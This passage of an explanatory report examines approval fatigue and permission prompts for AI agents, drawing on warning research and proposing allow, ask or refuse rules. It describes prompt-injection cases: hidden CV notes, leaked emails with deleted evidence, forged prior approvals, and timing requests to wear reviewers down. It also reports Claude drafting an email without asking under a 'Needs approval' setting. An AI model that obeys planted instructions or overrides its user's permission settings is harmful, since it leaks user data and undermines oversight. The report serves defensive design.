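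The swapped command in Anthropic's experiment was dangerous by itself. Users would probably stop even fewer calls that are dangerous only because of earlier calls, unless the prompt mentions the earlier calls.

### Do people refuse more often when the host asks less?

If reviewers have limited attention, a host should save its prompts for the calls that matter. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) compares two hypothetical guards for the same coding agent. One asks only five times, and its reviewer reads each request. The other also asks about routine actions, and its reviewer is clicking automatically by the three-hundredth approval. Each needless prompt leaves the reviewer with less attention for a dangerous one.

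Yan's experiment does not support the idea that fewer prompts are enough by themselves. A second group of participants saw prompts for only ten of the 18 actions. A model had selected these ten, which included all seven unwanted actions. A third group first wrote their own rules for four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something, choosing whether the assistant could always do each kind, had to ask, or could never do it.

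| Group | People | Prompts per person | Unwanted actions approved when prompted | Unwanted actions stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asked about every action | 34 | 18.0 | 40.3% | 59.6% |
| Asked about actions a model selected | 44 | 10.0 | 46.1% | 53.9% |
| Asked according to their own rules | 35 | 10.9 | 66.8% | 39.6% |

The two groups with fewer prompts stopped fewer unwanted actions. The people who wrote rules chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules and then approved two-thirds of the unwanted actions they were asked about. Some of these approvals were for actions that participants had said, before the simulated day began, the assistant should never take. Participants got prompts about such actions in 56 cases and approved them in 24.

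Part of the third group's high approval rate could be a selection effect. Participants who chose "never" for private data saw no prompts about it, so the remaining prompts went to people who were more open to approving. Participants also had nothing real at stake. The day was too short to tire anyone, since the first group averaged 142 seconds for all 18 decisions, or about eight seconds each. The user study by Hossain and colleagues, in which 80 volunteers made 12 decisions each, has the same limitation.

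Researchers who study longer sessions have sometimes had to assume fatigue instead of measuring it. In *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026), simulated users become more likely to approve with each prompt in a session of ten tasks. The best policy for asking depended on how quickly the simulated users tired, which was also an assumption.

People's answers matter as much as the patterns do. When the host responds to a match by asking, it stops an attack only if the pattern matches and the user then rejects the call. If *d* is the detection rate and *r* is the share of dangerous prompts that users reject, then

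share of attacks stopped = *d* × *r*.

For the lineage monitor built by Hossain and colleagues, *d* is 89.2%. If users rejected dangerous prompts as rarely as Anthropic's testers did, asking would stop about 12% of attacks. If they rejected them as often as Yan's first group did, it would stop about 53%. Yan's prompts described each action in plain language, including the recipient or the amount, and more than a third of them were about an unwanted action. A developer in a long session sees mostly technical commands, nearly all of them harmless, so 12% is probably more realistic for coding agents that ask about every command.

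### Noticing a compromised agent

A user who doesn't notice anything wrong has little reason to reject a call. In *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) had 303 online participants each work through three of nine scenarios with an agent that an attacker had manipulated. In one, an email assistant leaked private information in an automatic reply and then deleted the evidence. In another, a hidden note in a CV changed the agent's ranking of job candidates. Afterwards, the researchers asked participants whether they had noticed anything unusual.

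When the only warning was a notice at the start, 8.6% of participants noticed something, counting those who answered "yes" or "unsure", and 2.7% could describe the attack correctly. The share who noticed something rose to 20% with a small reminder beside each of the agent's responses, and to 25% with an alert that interrupted the work when the agent produced suspicious output. Technical expertise didn't help. Among participants who saw only the notice, 6.8% of those with advanced technical skills noticed something, compared with 9.6% of the others.

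The alert helped most where the output was easy to check. It raised the share of people who noticed from about 10% to 50% for web searches, but only from 9% to 15% for the email assistant, the scenario most like the emailed secrets file. Each scenario had about 20 people, so 15% is three people.

The differences between the warnings are less certain than the low baseline. Li and colleagues say they randomly assigned participants to three groups of about 100, but they report results for groups of 183, 60 and 60. The reported overall rate of 14.1% matches the second set. Such unequal groups make it less certain that the warnings alone caused the differences. The study also didn't include permission prompts, so it measures what people notice rather than what they approve.

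Warnings can make people trust an agent more. Participants who saw reminders or alerts but missed the attack often reported greater trust afterwards, and some took the alerts as a sign that the system was protecting them. Similarly, Yan's participants felt in control in all three groups, including the one that stopped the fewest unwanted actions.

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) also found misplaced confidence in a study that tracked the gaze of 36 people as they programmed with a coding agent. Participants readily found defects that made an automatic check fail, but they often missed defects that the automatic checks didn't catch, while feeling highly confident. Many looked at the code but ran generic checks that could not have exposed the problem. A data leak usually resembles the defects that automatic checks miss, because nothing visibly fails when the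 agent sends an email.

Seeing an attack succeed may not change people's behaviour either. In the experiment described in *The Obvious Invisible Threat* (2025), participants were just as willing to delegate tasks after watching agents fall for attacks as before, though they may not have realised they had seen any attacks.

### Changes over months

Fatigue within a session is different from a gradual loss of caution over months of use. The best data on this gradual loss comes from code review. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed pull requests from coding agents on GitHub in 2025. The approval rate rose from 30.1% in the first half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the second half. Comments per review fell by 22% between the earliest and the latest tenth of reviews.

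In the same repositories, approvals of code written by people fell from 37.8% in January to 29.1% in June, so the reviewers had not become more lenient in general. The agents' pull requests had not become smaller either. Yu and colleagues consider habituation the most likely explanation, mainly because the reviewers whose approval rates rose most also tended to cut their comments most. But better code also needs fewer comments, and the agents received updates during the study. Without a measure of code quality, the data cannot show whether reviewers became careless or had good reason to trust the agents more.

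Reviewing a pull request also differs from answering a permission prompt. Reviewers typically took hours to respond, and their approval rate was far lower than the 97% at which Claude Code users approve prompts.

The evidence on how people's responses to permission prompts change over the long term is self-reported. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. A third said they had become less careful over time. Nearly half said they read requests carefully, a third said they skimmed them, and a fifth said they approved by default. One interviewee complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something". People tend to overstate their diligence, so the true share of careful readers is probably lower.

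More than three-quarters of the survey's respondents said they look more closely at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges, and 64% said they do so when a request is unexpected. Both habits make sense for single calls, but neither helps much when an expected request completes a harmful sequence, as with the invoice file sent to the auditor.

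## What do browser, phone and hospital alerts show about repeated warnings?

Anthropic's experiment with swapped commands measured how often testers approved a dangerous command, but not why. Research on older kinds of warning suggests three explanations. People may stop noticing a warning they have seen many times. They may dismiss an unfamiliar warning because it looks like others they have dismissed. Or they may overlook a danger because dangers are rare.

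### Habituation

Habituation is the weakening of a person's response to something they see or hear repeatedly. In the usual account, the brain compares each warning with its memory of earlier ones and pays less attention when they match. This process is automatic and starts quickly. *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain* (Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues) reported a sharp drop in activity in the brain's visual areas when people saw a warning for only the second time.

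Vance, Jenkins and colleagues (2018), in *Tuning Out Security Warnings*, followed the decline in attention for longer. In their first experiment, 15 people spent half an hour in a brain scanner on each of five days. They saw 40 different warnings four times a day, mixed with other screenshots. Half of the warnings always looked the same, and the others switched between four designs, such as a red background or a shaking animation. Participants' eyes rested on an average of 9.1 points per image on the first day and 7.35 on the fifth. Attention recovered only partly overnight, and it fell more slowly for the warnings that changed.

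The second experiment measured behaviour, because people can glance at a warning and still obey it. For three working weeks, 102 students installed and ranked three apps a day on their own phones, using an app store that the researchers had secretly built. A warning before each installation listed the app's permissions. The researchers told the students never to install an app that could charge their credit card, delete their photos, record audio at any time or sell their browsing data, and quizzed them on this list beforehand.

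At the start, students rejected 87% of the apps with a forbidden permission. By the end, those whose warnings always looked the same rejected 55%, and those whose warnings kept changing rejected 76%. Everyone had passed the quiz, so ignorance can't explain the decline. But nothing bad happened to students who installed a forbidden app, so some may have learned that the warnings didn't matter. Vance and colleagues acknowledge this but reply that ignoring the changing warnings had no consequences either, and rejections still fell less among students who saw them.

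In the study's statistical model, each additional warning multiplied the odds that a student would reject a forbidden app by about 0.973 when the warning's design stayed the same and 0.988 when it changed. The students saw an average of 4.74 warnings a day, or about 71 in three weeks. Over 71 warnings, a factor of 0.973 compounds to about 0.15, which would reduce odds of seven to one to roughly even.

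A coding agent can produce 71 prompts in a day. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* gives the example of a single request to restructure a login module, which can trigger dozens. It's uncertain whether prompts this close together would each do as much damage as in the experiment, or more because there is less time to recover. The students' odds of rejecting a forbidden app were about 2.2 times as high after a break of at least a day, though this estimate only just passed a one-sided significance test.

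Vance and colleagues summarise a 2013 online experiment that is closer to the pace of an agent session. After a rapid run of dialogs, only 14% of participants immediately noticed that the text had changed. In a follow-up, showing the dialog more often cut the share who noticed by about two-thirds.

### Learned dismissal

A person can also dismiss a dialog they have never seen before. In *Trained to accept?*, Böhme and Köpsell (2010) showed 12 versions of a consent dialog to 80,000 users of an online privacy tool. Polite requests and button labels that presented the decision as voluntary reduced consent, although findings in social psychology suggested that a polite request would increase it.

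Böhme and Köpsell attribute this to software licence agreements, which people must accept before they can use a program. Users learn that clicking "accept" closes the box, and the more a new dialog resembles a licence agreement, the more readily they accept it without thinking. Another possible reason is that the polite versions made it clearer that users could refuse.

Studies of security warnings provide similar evidence. In a 2009 laboratory study that Vance and colleagues cite, participants remembered how they had answered earlier browser warnings and gave the same answer to new ones, even when the risk was different. In another study, 81% of participants ignored a warning about a download, and more than half of those who ignored it later blamed their daily exposure to warnings in general.

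Learned dismissal is a particular problem for agents because a prompt to approve emailing a file of secrets may have the same layout and buttons as one to approve running the project's tests. Approving lets the work continue, as it does with a licence agreement. Users could also bring the habit from other software. Böhme (2011), in *The security cost of cheap user interaction*, argued that every false alarm or needless prompt harms all the other warnings that depend on the same person's attention. That harm doesn't fall on the developer who adds the prompt.

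### Rare dangers

Even people who are looking for a danger miss it more often when it is rare. In an artificial baggage-screening task run by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, people missed 7% of targets when 50% of searches contained one, but 30% when only 1% did, as *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* reports. Searchers who seldom find anything become less willing to report a target and give up sooner. They also look at fewer of the objects in each image, according to *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats*.

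Even experts can miss more problems when problems are rare. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the normal work of a hospital's screening service over nine months. Six radiologists later reviewed the same 100 cases in a separate session where cancer was common. Radiologists missed a much higher percentage of the cancers during normal work than in the separate session.

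Sawyer and Hancock (2018), in *Hacking The Human*, found the effect in an office task. Each participant handled 300 emails, of which 1%, 5% or 20% were attacks, and the attacks were significantly more likely to succeed at the 1% rate. The experiment was small, with 33 participants, all students, according to the security company Kaspersky. If the researchers divided them evenly among the three rates, the result for the 1% rate comes from about 33 attacks, three for each of 11 people.

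Agent prompts can easily be this lopsided. If one case in 1,000 is an attack, only about 2% of prompts from the lineage monitor described earlier would be about an attack, compared with about 0.2% of prompts from the five generic rules.

Sawyer and Hancock describe a "prevalence paradox" in which, as automated defences stop more attacks, people become more likely to miss the rest. Whether this happens with an agent's confirmation prompts depends on which calls the host filters out. If the host blocks obvious attacks but still asks about every other call, dangerous prompts become rarer and users should get worse at spotting them. If it stops asking about harmless calls, a larger share of the remaining prompts is dangerous, which should help users notice them.

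Other remedies have a poor record. Wolfe and colleagues tried seven, including slowing people down and having them search in pairs. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that only one increased the detection of rare targets. It gave people short bursts of searching in which targets were common and they were told whether they had been right, but it also increased false alarms. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that planting occasional test cases among the real ones detected no more cancers than having two people read each image.

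### Browser warnings that most people obeyed

The survey *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* compares approval fatigue to browser security. It says users click through "90%+" of SSL warnings, which browsers show when they can't confirm a website's identity, without reading them. The source cited for that figure is a study of how security analysts deal with alarms at work, not a study of browser warnings.

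The best field data give lower figures. Akhawe and Felt (2013), in *Alice in Warningland*, recorded more than 25 million warnings in Firefox and Chrome, using data from people who had agreed to share it. The table shows how often users clicked through to the site:

| Warning | Firefox | Chrome |
|---|---|---|
| Site may install malware | 7.2% | 23.2% |
| Site may be phishing for passwords | 9.1% | 18.0% |
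| SSL | 33.0% | 70.2% |

Some of the laboratory studies that Akhawe and Felt review found clickthrough rates of 90% or more. In a 2009 experiment, 90% to 100% of participants clicked through the SSL warnings in Firefox 2 and Internet Explorer 7, but only 55% to 60% did so in Firefox 3. When other researchers repeated the experiment, more than 40% of participants said the laboratory had influenced them, because they felt safe there or wanted to finish the task. The test setting may have influenced Anthropic's testers in the same way.

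In both browsers, people clicked through SSL warnings at least three times as often as malware or phishing warnings. One likely reason is that SSL warnings were less reliable. A badly configured but harmless server also triggers them, and an earlier study had found such false warnings on 20% of the thousand most popular SSL sites. The malware and phishing warnings came from a list of dangerous sites that was almost always right. But the warnings also differed in wording and appearance, so reliability may not explain the whole gap.

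The difference between the browsers is harder to interpret. Firefox required three clicks to get past an SSL warning and Chrome only one, but Akhawe and Felt doubt that this mattered much, because people clicked through Chrome's malware warning more often than Firefox's even though it took more clicks. Chrome also didn't let users bypass SSL warnings on some sensitive sites, such as PayPal, so its figure leaves out sites where people might have been most careful. Akhawe and Felt estimate that this could account for up to 15 points of the 37-percentage-point difference.

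Firefox remembered SSL exceptions by default, while Chrome asked again on every visit. Suppose someone leaves one site after an SSL warning and visits another site nine times despite its warning. In Firefox, that person sees two warnings and clicks through one, a clickthrough rate of 50%. In Chrome, the same person sees ten warnings and clicks through nine, a rate of 90%. Approval rates for agents have the same problem, because each standing permission removes a series of approvals from the count without making the user more careful.

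A warning's content made a difference when people could see it. Chrome named the specific error in its main text, and click-through rates ranged from 57% for an expired certificate to 82% for one from an unknown issuer. Firefox listed the errors only in a later dialog, where click-through rates were 80% to 88% for all the common errors. Hardly anyone looked for more information. Chrome users clicked "Help me understand" on 1.6% of SSL warnings, and no Firefox user in the sample opened "Technical Details".

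Google later redesigned Chrome's SSL warning, using visual cues to steer people towards the safe choice. The share of users who heeded the warning rose from 37% to 62%. Design can also steer people away from the safe choice. *(Un)informed Consent* (2019) describes a field experiment with 82,890 visitors to a German shopping site. The position of a cookie notice, the number of choices and the emphasis on particular buttons all affected how visitors responded.

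Technical skill does not reliably make people heed warnings. Linux users, who tend to be more technical, clicked through 35% of Firefox's phishing warnings, compared with 9% for Windows users, even though Linux offers no extra protection against phishing. For Chrome's malware warning, however, Windows users clicked through more often than Linux users.

### A screen before every installation

Android's early permission screens were much less effective than the malware warnings. Felt, Ha and colleagues (2012), in *Android Permissions*, surveyed 308 Android users online and observed 25 more in a laboratory. Only 17% of each group paid attention to the permissions when installing an app, and just 3% of survey respondents correctly answered all three questions about what particular permissions allowed.

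At that time, Android showed the list before every installation, whether or not anything was wrong with the app. Users therefore couldn't treat its appearance as a sign of danger, and had to judge the risk from technical descriptions that few understood. A host that asks for confirmation of every tool call puts its users in a similar position. A prompt that appears only when a pattern matches is more like a malware warning, if the pattern is usually right.

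### Drug alerts in hospitals

Prescribing software warns doctors when, for example, a new drug could interact dangerously with one the patient already takes. Doctors override most of these alerts. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (2020), a review of 23 studies by Poly, Islam and colleagues, found average override rates of 46% to 96%. The share of overrides that were appropriate ranged from 29% to 100%. A high override rate can therefore mean that doctors are ignoring good advice or that the software gives a lot of bad advice.

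The number of alerts itself seems to affect whether people accept them. *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) analysed three and a half years of records from 112 primary care clinicians. Each additional reminder in a patient's visit made the clinician 30% less likely to accept a reminder. If that effect compounds, three extra reminders cut the likelihood to about a third of its original level. Acceptance also fell as more of the reminders repeated earlier ones for the same patient. Seeing more patients had no clear effect on acceptance.

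Ancker and colleagues also looked for habituation by tracking newly introduced reminders. Clinicians did not become less likely to accept these over time, whereas the students grew more tolerant of risky apps. Clinicians may have kept considering reminders that were useful for each new patient. If so, removing repeats and showing fewer alerts together would help more than changing how the alerts look.

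Ranking alerts by severity is another option. *Tiering Drug–Drug Interaction Alerts by Severity Increases Compliance Rates* (Paterno, Maviglia and colleagues, 2009) compared two academic hospitals that used the same service to detect drug interactions. One ranked its alerts and interrupted doctors only for the more serious ones, while the other treated all alerts alike. Across 71,350 alerts, doctors complied with 29% at the first hospital and 10% at the second.

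For the most severe interactions, compliance was 100% with ranking and 34% without, but the first hospital's software blocked those orders, so the 100% doesn't show that doctors paid more attention. The moderately severe alerts are a fairer test because doctors at both hospitals could override them, and compliance with those was again 29% with ranking and 10% without. Because this was a comparison of two hospitals rather than a randomised trial, differences between their doctors or patients may explain part of the gap.

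### Judging someone else's action

Browser warnings and drug alerts interrupt something people have chosen to do themselves. They know which page they wanted or why they prescribed the drug, and obeying the warning means giving up the page or the prescription. An agent prompt interrupts a step the agent chose. Users may find that step easier to refuse because they have no attachment to it, but harder to judge because they have to work out why the agent chose it. The browser and hospital studies can't show which effect is stronger.

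Radiologists and baggage screeners are closer to an agent's user because they also judge something they did not create. The findings on rare dangers are therefore especially relevant, although a prompt is a short text rather than an image to search. Habituation should carry over too, because it depends on repetition, regardless of who started the action.

The success of malware warnings is less likely to carry over to agent prompts. Those warnings were almost always right, and most people could avoid the danger by leaving the page. Alarms from a pattern database will mostly be false if attacks are rare, and refusing a call can hold up work the user asked for. Changing the look of a prompt also has a limit. The students in the app-store experiment knew exactly which permissions to reject, so they only had to keep reading the prompts. An agent's user also needs the prompt to show any earlier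 calls that matter.

An attacker may also be able to choose when the user sees a risky request. Planted instructions could make an agent ask for approval of a long series of harmless actions before a harmful one. Sawyer and Hancock consider a related tactic, in which an attacker deliberately keeps attacks rare so that the person checking for them stops expecting any.

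## When should the host allow, ask or refuse?

A prompt is worth showing only if the harm it is likely to prevent outweighs the interruption. Suppose a pending call has a probability *p* of causing harm, the harm would cost *L*, and the user would stop a harmful call with probability *r*. Asking then prevents an expected loss of *p* × *r* × *L*. If an interruption costs *c*, the host should ask rather than allow the call when

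*p* × *r* × *L* > *c*.

Because the terms multiply, a prompt about a catastrophic call is worthless if the user approves everything. If the user can't be trusted, *r* is also close to zero, so the host has to refuse the call or alert someone else.

This way of deciding when to interrupt goes back to Horvitz, in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999). Horvitz described LookOut, a Microsoft system that read the email a user had open and estimated the probability that the user wanted to schedule a meeting. Depending on that probability and on the costs and benefits, LookOut did nothing, asked the user, or went ahead and filled in an appointment. If *q* is the probability, judging by the email, that the user wants the action, the expected value of acting is

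*q* × (value of a wanted action) + (1 − *q*) × (value of an unwanted action).

The expected value of not acting has the same form. The two expected values are equal at a threshold value of *q*, and the system should act only when *q* is above that threshold. Horvitz also wanted such systems to consider the burden of bothering a user needlessly.

The rule for agents needs the extra term *r* because people often misjudge an agent's action, whereas they seldom give a wrong answer about whether they want to schedule a meeting.

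### The cost of one more prompt

The cost *c* includes the time the user takes to read and answer the prompt and get back to other work, the risk that the user rejects a harmless call, and the user's reduced attention to later prompts.

The app-store experiment by Vance and colleagues gives a rough idea of how much an extra prompt could weaken later ones. Each additional warning with an unchanging design multiplied the odds that a student would reject a forbidden app by about 0.973. If the same factor applied to a user who stops 17% of dangerous calls, one more prompt would reduce that share to about 16.6%. If there is a 2% chance that the host will ask about a dangerous call later in the session, and the harm would take 50 hours to repair, the extra prompt adds about 14 seconds of expected repair work. That is roughly as long as it takes to answer the prompt. The students saw about five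 warnings a day, so the factor for an agent's user could be quite different.

### Reversibility, destination and the user's request

Reversibility mainly changes *L*. If an agent spoils a file that has a backup, the loss is the time it takes to restore the file, provided somebody notices, but nobody can recall a leaked password. *Magentic-UI* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) describes a Microsoft research prototype in which developers mark each type of action as always, maybe or never irreversible. Uploading a file is always irreversible, so the prototype asks the user first. Scrolling a page is never irreversible, so the prototype scrolls without asking. Clicking a button may be irreversible, so a language model decides whether the click needs approval. A host can also make some actions reversible, for example by holding outgoing email for ten minutes or moving deleted files to a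 recycle bin, and then allow them without a prompt.

The destination affects both *p* and *L*. A secret sent to a colleague does less damage than one sent to a stranger, and an address the user has never written to is more likely to belong to an attacker. Magentic-UI lets users list the websites an agent may visit and asks before visiting any other. But as the Claude Cowork case showed, an attacker may be able to collect data even at an approved destination.

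An explicit request from the user lowers *p* and makes a wrong refusal worse. If the user wrote "send the settings file to our supplier", a prompt that asks whether to send it adds little. However, the host has to be sure that the request came from the user. In *LivePI*, Zhao, Bhaskar and Dobriban (2026) attacked OpenClaw, an agent with access to email, chat and files, on a real server with test accounts. In some of the texts they planted, they invented a chain of reviewers who had already approved the action. In others, they wrote that the user had approved it before the session lost its memory, and that the agent didn't need to ask again. Attacks through group chats succeeded in all 15 cases with each of five models. OpenClaw passed every group member's message to the model in the "user" role, so a stranger's message looked like a request from the owner.

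A host should take requests and approvals only from its own record of what the authenticated user typed or clicked. The request must also cover the pending call. For example, a request to fix a configuration error does not cover emailing passwords.

### Asking about everything or only about matches

This example combines figures from separate studies, so it is only a rough guide. In Anthropic's experiment, testers stopped about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. In the AgentDojo recordings, Kekatos and colleagues' five generic rules caught about 70% of successful attacks.

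A host that asks about every call puts every attack in front of the user. If the user stops 5% of them, the host stops 5% overall. A host that asks only when a pattern matches stops 0.70 × *r*. This is the better policy once

*r* > 0.05 / 0.70 ≈ 7.1%.

If fewer prompts kept users at the 17% rate, the host would stop 0.70 × 0.17 = 11.9% of attacks. Refusing every match would stop 70% but would also block something in about 29% of harmless runs.

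The break-even point is more dependable than the 11.9%. Users need to become only slightly more attentive for the patterns to be worthwhile, even though 30% of attacks would no longer trigger a prompt. It is uncertain whether users would reach 17%, since the people who saw fewer prompts in Yan's experiment did not reject more of the unwanted actions.

### When refusing is better than asking

Refusing prevents the harm without relying on the user, but it blocks harmless calls too. Let *B* be the cost of blocking a harmless call. If users approve every harmless call, the expected costs are:

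| Verdict | Expected cost |
|---|---|
| Allow | *pL* |
| Ask | *c* + *p*(1 − *r*)*L* |
| Refuse | (1 − *p*)*B* |

The host should choose the verdict with the lowest cost. Asking is better than allowing when *p* > *c* / (*rL*), and refusing is better than asking when

*p* > (*B* − *c*) / (*B* + (1 − *r*)*L*).

Suppose a leak would take 50 hours to repair, a wrongly blocked call costs 20 minutes and a prompt costs 30 seconds. These values are made up, but they show how much depends on the user:

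| Share of dangerous calls the user stops | Allow if harm is rarer than | Refuse if harm is more common than |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1 in 300 | 1 in 147 |
| 17% | 1 in 1,020 | 1 in 129 |
| 60% | 1 in 3,600 | 1 in 63 |

The host should ask when the probability lies between the two limits. The more attentive the user is, the wider this range. If the user stopped fewer than about 2.5% of dangerous calls, asking would never be the best verdict.

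We can compare these limits with the accuracy of actual alarms. If one case in 1,000 is an attack, about one in 419 alarms from the five generic rules is true, compared with about one in 48 from the lineage monitor built by Hossain and colleagues. If the user stops 17% of dangerous calls, the host should ask when a generic rule fires but refuse when the lineage monitor detects a violation. If the user stops only 5%, the host should allow and log calls that match a generic rule.

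If two patterns detect the same danger, the host has more reason to refuse calls that match the more accurate one. Blocking also does less harm when the agent can finish the task another way, as agents using Sapien usually could in one set of tasks but not in the other.

This reasoning suggests the following verdicts for the eight patterns in the earlier catalogue. They are judgements rather than test results, and a company with different work might choose others.

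| Risky sequence | Suggested verdict | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Reads a secret, then sends a message outside | Refuse if the message or an attachment contains the secret, otherwise ask | A leak is permanent, but most messages sent after such a read are harmless |
| Reads a private record, then posts in public | Ask | The user may want to publish it |
| Downloads a program, then runs it | Run it in isolation, or refuse | Few users can judge the program from a prompt |
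| Fails to log in, then searches for other credentials | Refuse | The agent can ask the user for the right login |
| Reads an email, then pays an account named only there | Ask | The user can check the account with the supplier |
| Fails a safety check, then repeats the command with the check switched off | Refuse | The agent can usually fix the fault instead |
| Searches for a job by name, then cancels the closest match | Ask | Only the user knows which job they meant |
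| Reads a web page, then disables a server's security log | Refuse | Ordinary work seldom requires it |

Asking the user helps most when they know something the host doesn't, such as which job they meant. If neither the host nor the user can judge the danger, a prompt mostly shifts the blame to the user.

Zhao and colleagues built a gate for OpenClaw that divides calls in a similar way. Several rules examine each call, and the gate applies the strictest verdict. By default, it requires approval for calls that read email and blocks calls that read access keys. If the session has touched sensitive data and the next tool can move data, the gate asks the user. Stricter settings block the agent from sending data outside after it has accessed a secret. The gate also blocks network commands combined with signs of disguised code. After too many blocked calls in one session, it blocks all further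 calls so that a hijacked agent can't keep trying variations.

Together, this gate and a filter for planted instructions cut the success rate of the attacks on GPT-5.3-Codex from 27.2% to zero. In 123 ordinary tasks, the gate sent eight of 899 calls for approval and blocked one, so it interrupted at most 7% of the tasks. Zhao and colleagues had written seven of the rules for the resources that the attacks targeted, and they caution against treating the result as a general safety claim. They also count a call sent for approval as stopped, but users like Anthropic's testers would approve many of those calls.

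### Planning the work so that fewer calls need approval

The agent itself can reduce the number of prompts. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) presents Prudentia, a Microsoft agent built on FIDES. The model in FIDES isn't given the policies that its calls have to meet, so it may cause a violation that it could have avoided. Prudentia gives its model both the labels and the policies. Before the model reads untrusted data, it has to state why it needs the data and list the calls it plans to make afterwards.

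Kolluri and colleagues propose two measures of how much an agent depends on people. Let *v* be the number of calls in a session that break the policy and therefore need a person. The "HITL load" (for "human in the loop") is the sum of *v* over all completed tasks. TCR@*k* is the share of all tasks that the agent completes with *v* ≤ *k*, so TCR@0 counts the tasks it completes without help. TCR@*k* allows a fairer comparison between protected and unprotected agents. Earlier studies compared protected agents that could never ask for help with unprotected agents that needed no permission, which overstated how much the protection hindered agents.

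Prudentia can also ask the user to endorse untrusted text once, instead of asking for approval of each call that follows from it. Suppose an outside email contains a to-do list with ten items, each of which requires a consequential call. If Prudentia reads the email as untrusted data, the user has to approve all ten calls. If the user endorses the email, Prudentia treats the text as trusted and makes the calls without asking again. If it only needs to summarize the email, it can read the text without endorsement, and the user sees no prompt.

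The results on AgentDojo with OpenAI's o3-mini, averaged over five runs, show what each step contributes:

| Agent | Interventions in completed tasks | Tasks completed without help |
|---|---|---|
| Asks about every consequential call | 48.2 | 24.3% |
| Basic label tracking | 32.4 | 35.5% |
| FIDES | 18.8 | 50.1% |
| Prudentia | about 17 | 59.1% |

Prudentia's largest reduction in interventions relative to FIDES was with o4-mini, from 36.8 to 19.2, a factor of 1.9. The share of completed tasks fell slightly, from 75.7% to 73.2%. With o3-mini, most of the reduction came from label tracking and hiding untrusted data, which FIDES already does.

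No people took part in these tests. Kolluri and colleagues assumed that users would approve harmless calls and stop attacks, so *r*, as used here, was 100%. They also left failed tasks out of the load, although agents in those tasks often kept attempting calls that broke the policy. Real users would see prompts for some of those calls.

Endorsement also relies more on a single answer. A user who overlooks one planted line among the ten items approves it along with the rest. Asking about each call would give the user another chance to notice it, though they may be paying less attention by the ninth prompt. Endorsement therefore suits short texts that the user can read in full. Prudentia doesn't offer endorsement for private data. Kolluri and colleagues kept approval for each call because whether sharing is appropriate depends on the recipient and the situation.

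### When to interrupt a long task

An agent can also choose when to ask. For *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2026) first watched eight people supervise commercial agents. When a result looked wrong, participants usually went back to the beginning, looked for the first mistake, told the agent how to correct it and waited while it repeated the later steps.

The researchers turned this into a model that schedules checks to minimise total time. If the user last confirmed step *i* and the next check comes after step *j*, the expected time is

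time to check *j* + P(no error) × time for the rest + Σ P(first error at *m*) × (time to find, correct and redo from *m*, plus the rest).

The sum covers every step *m* from *i* + 1 to *j*. Frequent checks take time even when nothing is wrong, but a mistake can spoil many later steps if checks are rare. An agent that gets 90% of its steps right completes a ten-step task without a mistake only about 35% of the time. The program works backwards from the end of the task to find the best next check for each starting point.

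Forty-eight people then supervised simulated agents that shopped, edited images and played a cooking game. Each person tried both the model's schedule of intermediate checks and a single check at the end. Intermediate checks cut the average time per task from 265 to 229 seconds, or by 13.54%, and 81% of participants preferred them. They saved about 29% of the time when the agent made an error early in the task and about 2% when the error came in the middle, but added 4.5% when it came late. Each check took 38% less time because participants had fewer steps to review.

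Zhou and colleagues studied mistakes, not attacks, and compared their schedule only with checking at the end. Three of the model's assumptions fail for a data leak:

- The agent can redo a bad step, but nobody can redo an email that has already reached a stranger.
- A check always reveals an existing error. Even in the researchers' own preliminary study, participants failed to identify one in five of 40 trials.
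- Errors occur with known probabilities, whereas an attacker can choose the moment.

The researchers suggest mandatory checks before high-stakes actions, regardless of the schedule. For a risky sequence, the natural time to ask is just before the sink. Asking when the agent opens the secrets file would interrupt many sessions in which it never sends anything. Asking earlier makes sense when one answer covers many later calls, as when the user endorses the to-do list.

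### What current products offer

Most products have a fixed set of verdicts and leave the user to assign them. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* reports an April 2026 survey in which 15 of 21 agent systems ask for approval while the agent works. LangChain, a toolkit for building agents, also lets the user edit a call before approving it. Cursor, a code editor, gives administrators four levels: allow, warn, require an extra verification step, and deny.

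Coding agents also differ in their defaults. OpenAI's Codex starts in a restricted environment and asks when a call would cross its boundary. Aider has no such environment, and Claude Code lies in between. According to the survey, Anthropic found that letting commands run freely inside an isolated environment reduced Claude Code's confirmation prompts by 84%. This fits the rule above, because isolation lowers the possible loss from most commands.

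When Michael and Roesner tried five products in May and June 2026, they found that the settings did not always match what the products did:

| Product | Control offered to the user | Problem observed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude (chat) | "Always allow", "Needs approval" or "Blocked" for each permission | Created an email draft without asking under "Needs approval" |
| Claude Cowork | Prompts for access, such as reading or deleting files in a folder | No way to revoke access to files within the app |
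| ChatGPT (chat) | A prompt for every action covered by a permission policy | No way to approve actions in advance |
| ChatGPT (agent mode) | No permission settings for its remote browser | Opened Gmail without asking |
| Codex | Prompts, with optional automated review | Automated review covers all tools in the session or none |

In the first case, a model had apparently inferred the user's permission from the request. Creating a draft is harmless and easy to undo, so allowing it may have been right. But the user had chosen a setting that was supposed to trigger a prompt, and could turn off the hidden review only by blocking the tool. The April survey had reported that no product relied on a model alone to decide whether an action was safe, but that looked doubtful a month or two later. These products change quickly, and some of the problems may no longer exist.

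None of the five products offered settings for sequences of tool calls. A user could allow or block email, for example, but could not choose to block it only after the agent had read a secret.

### Limiting standing permissions
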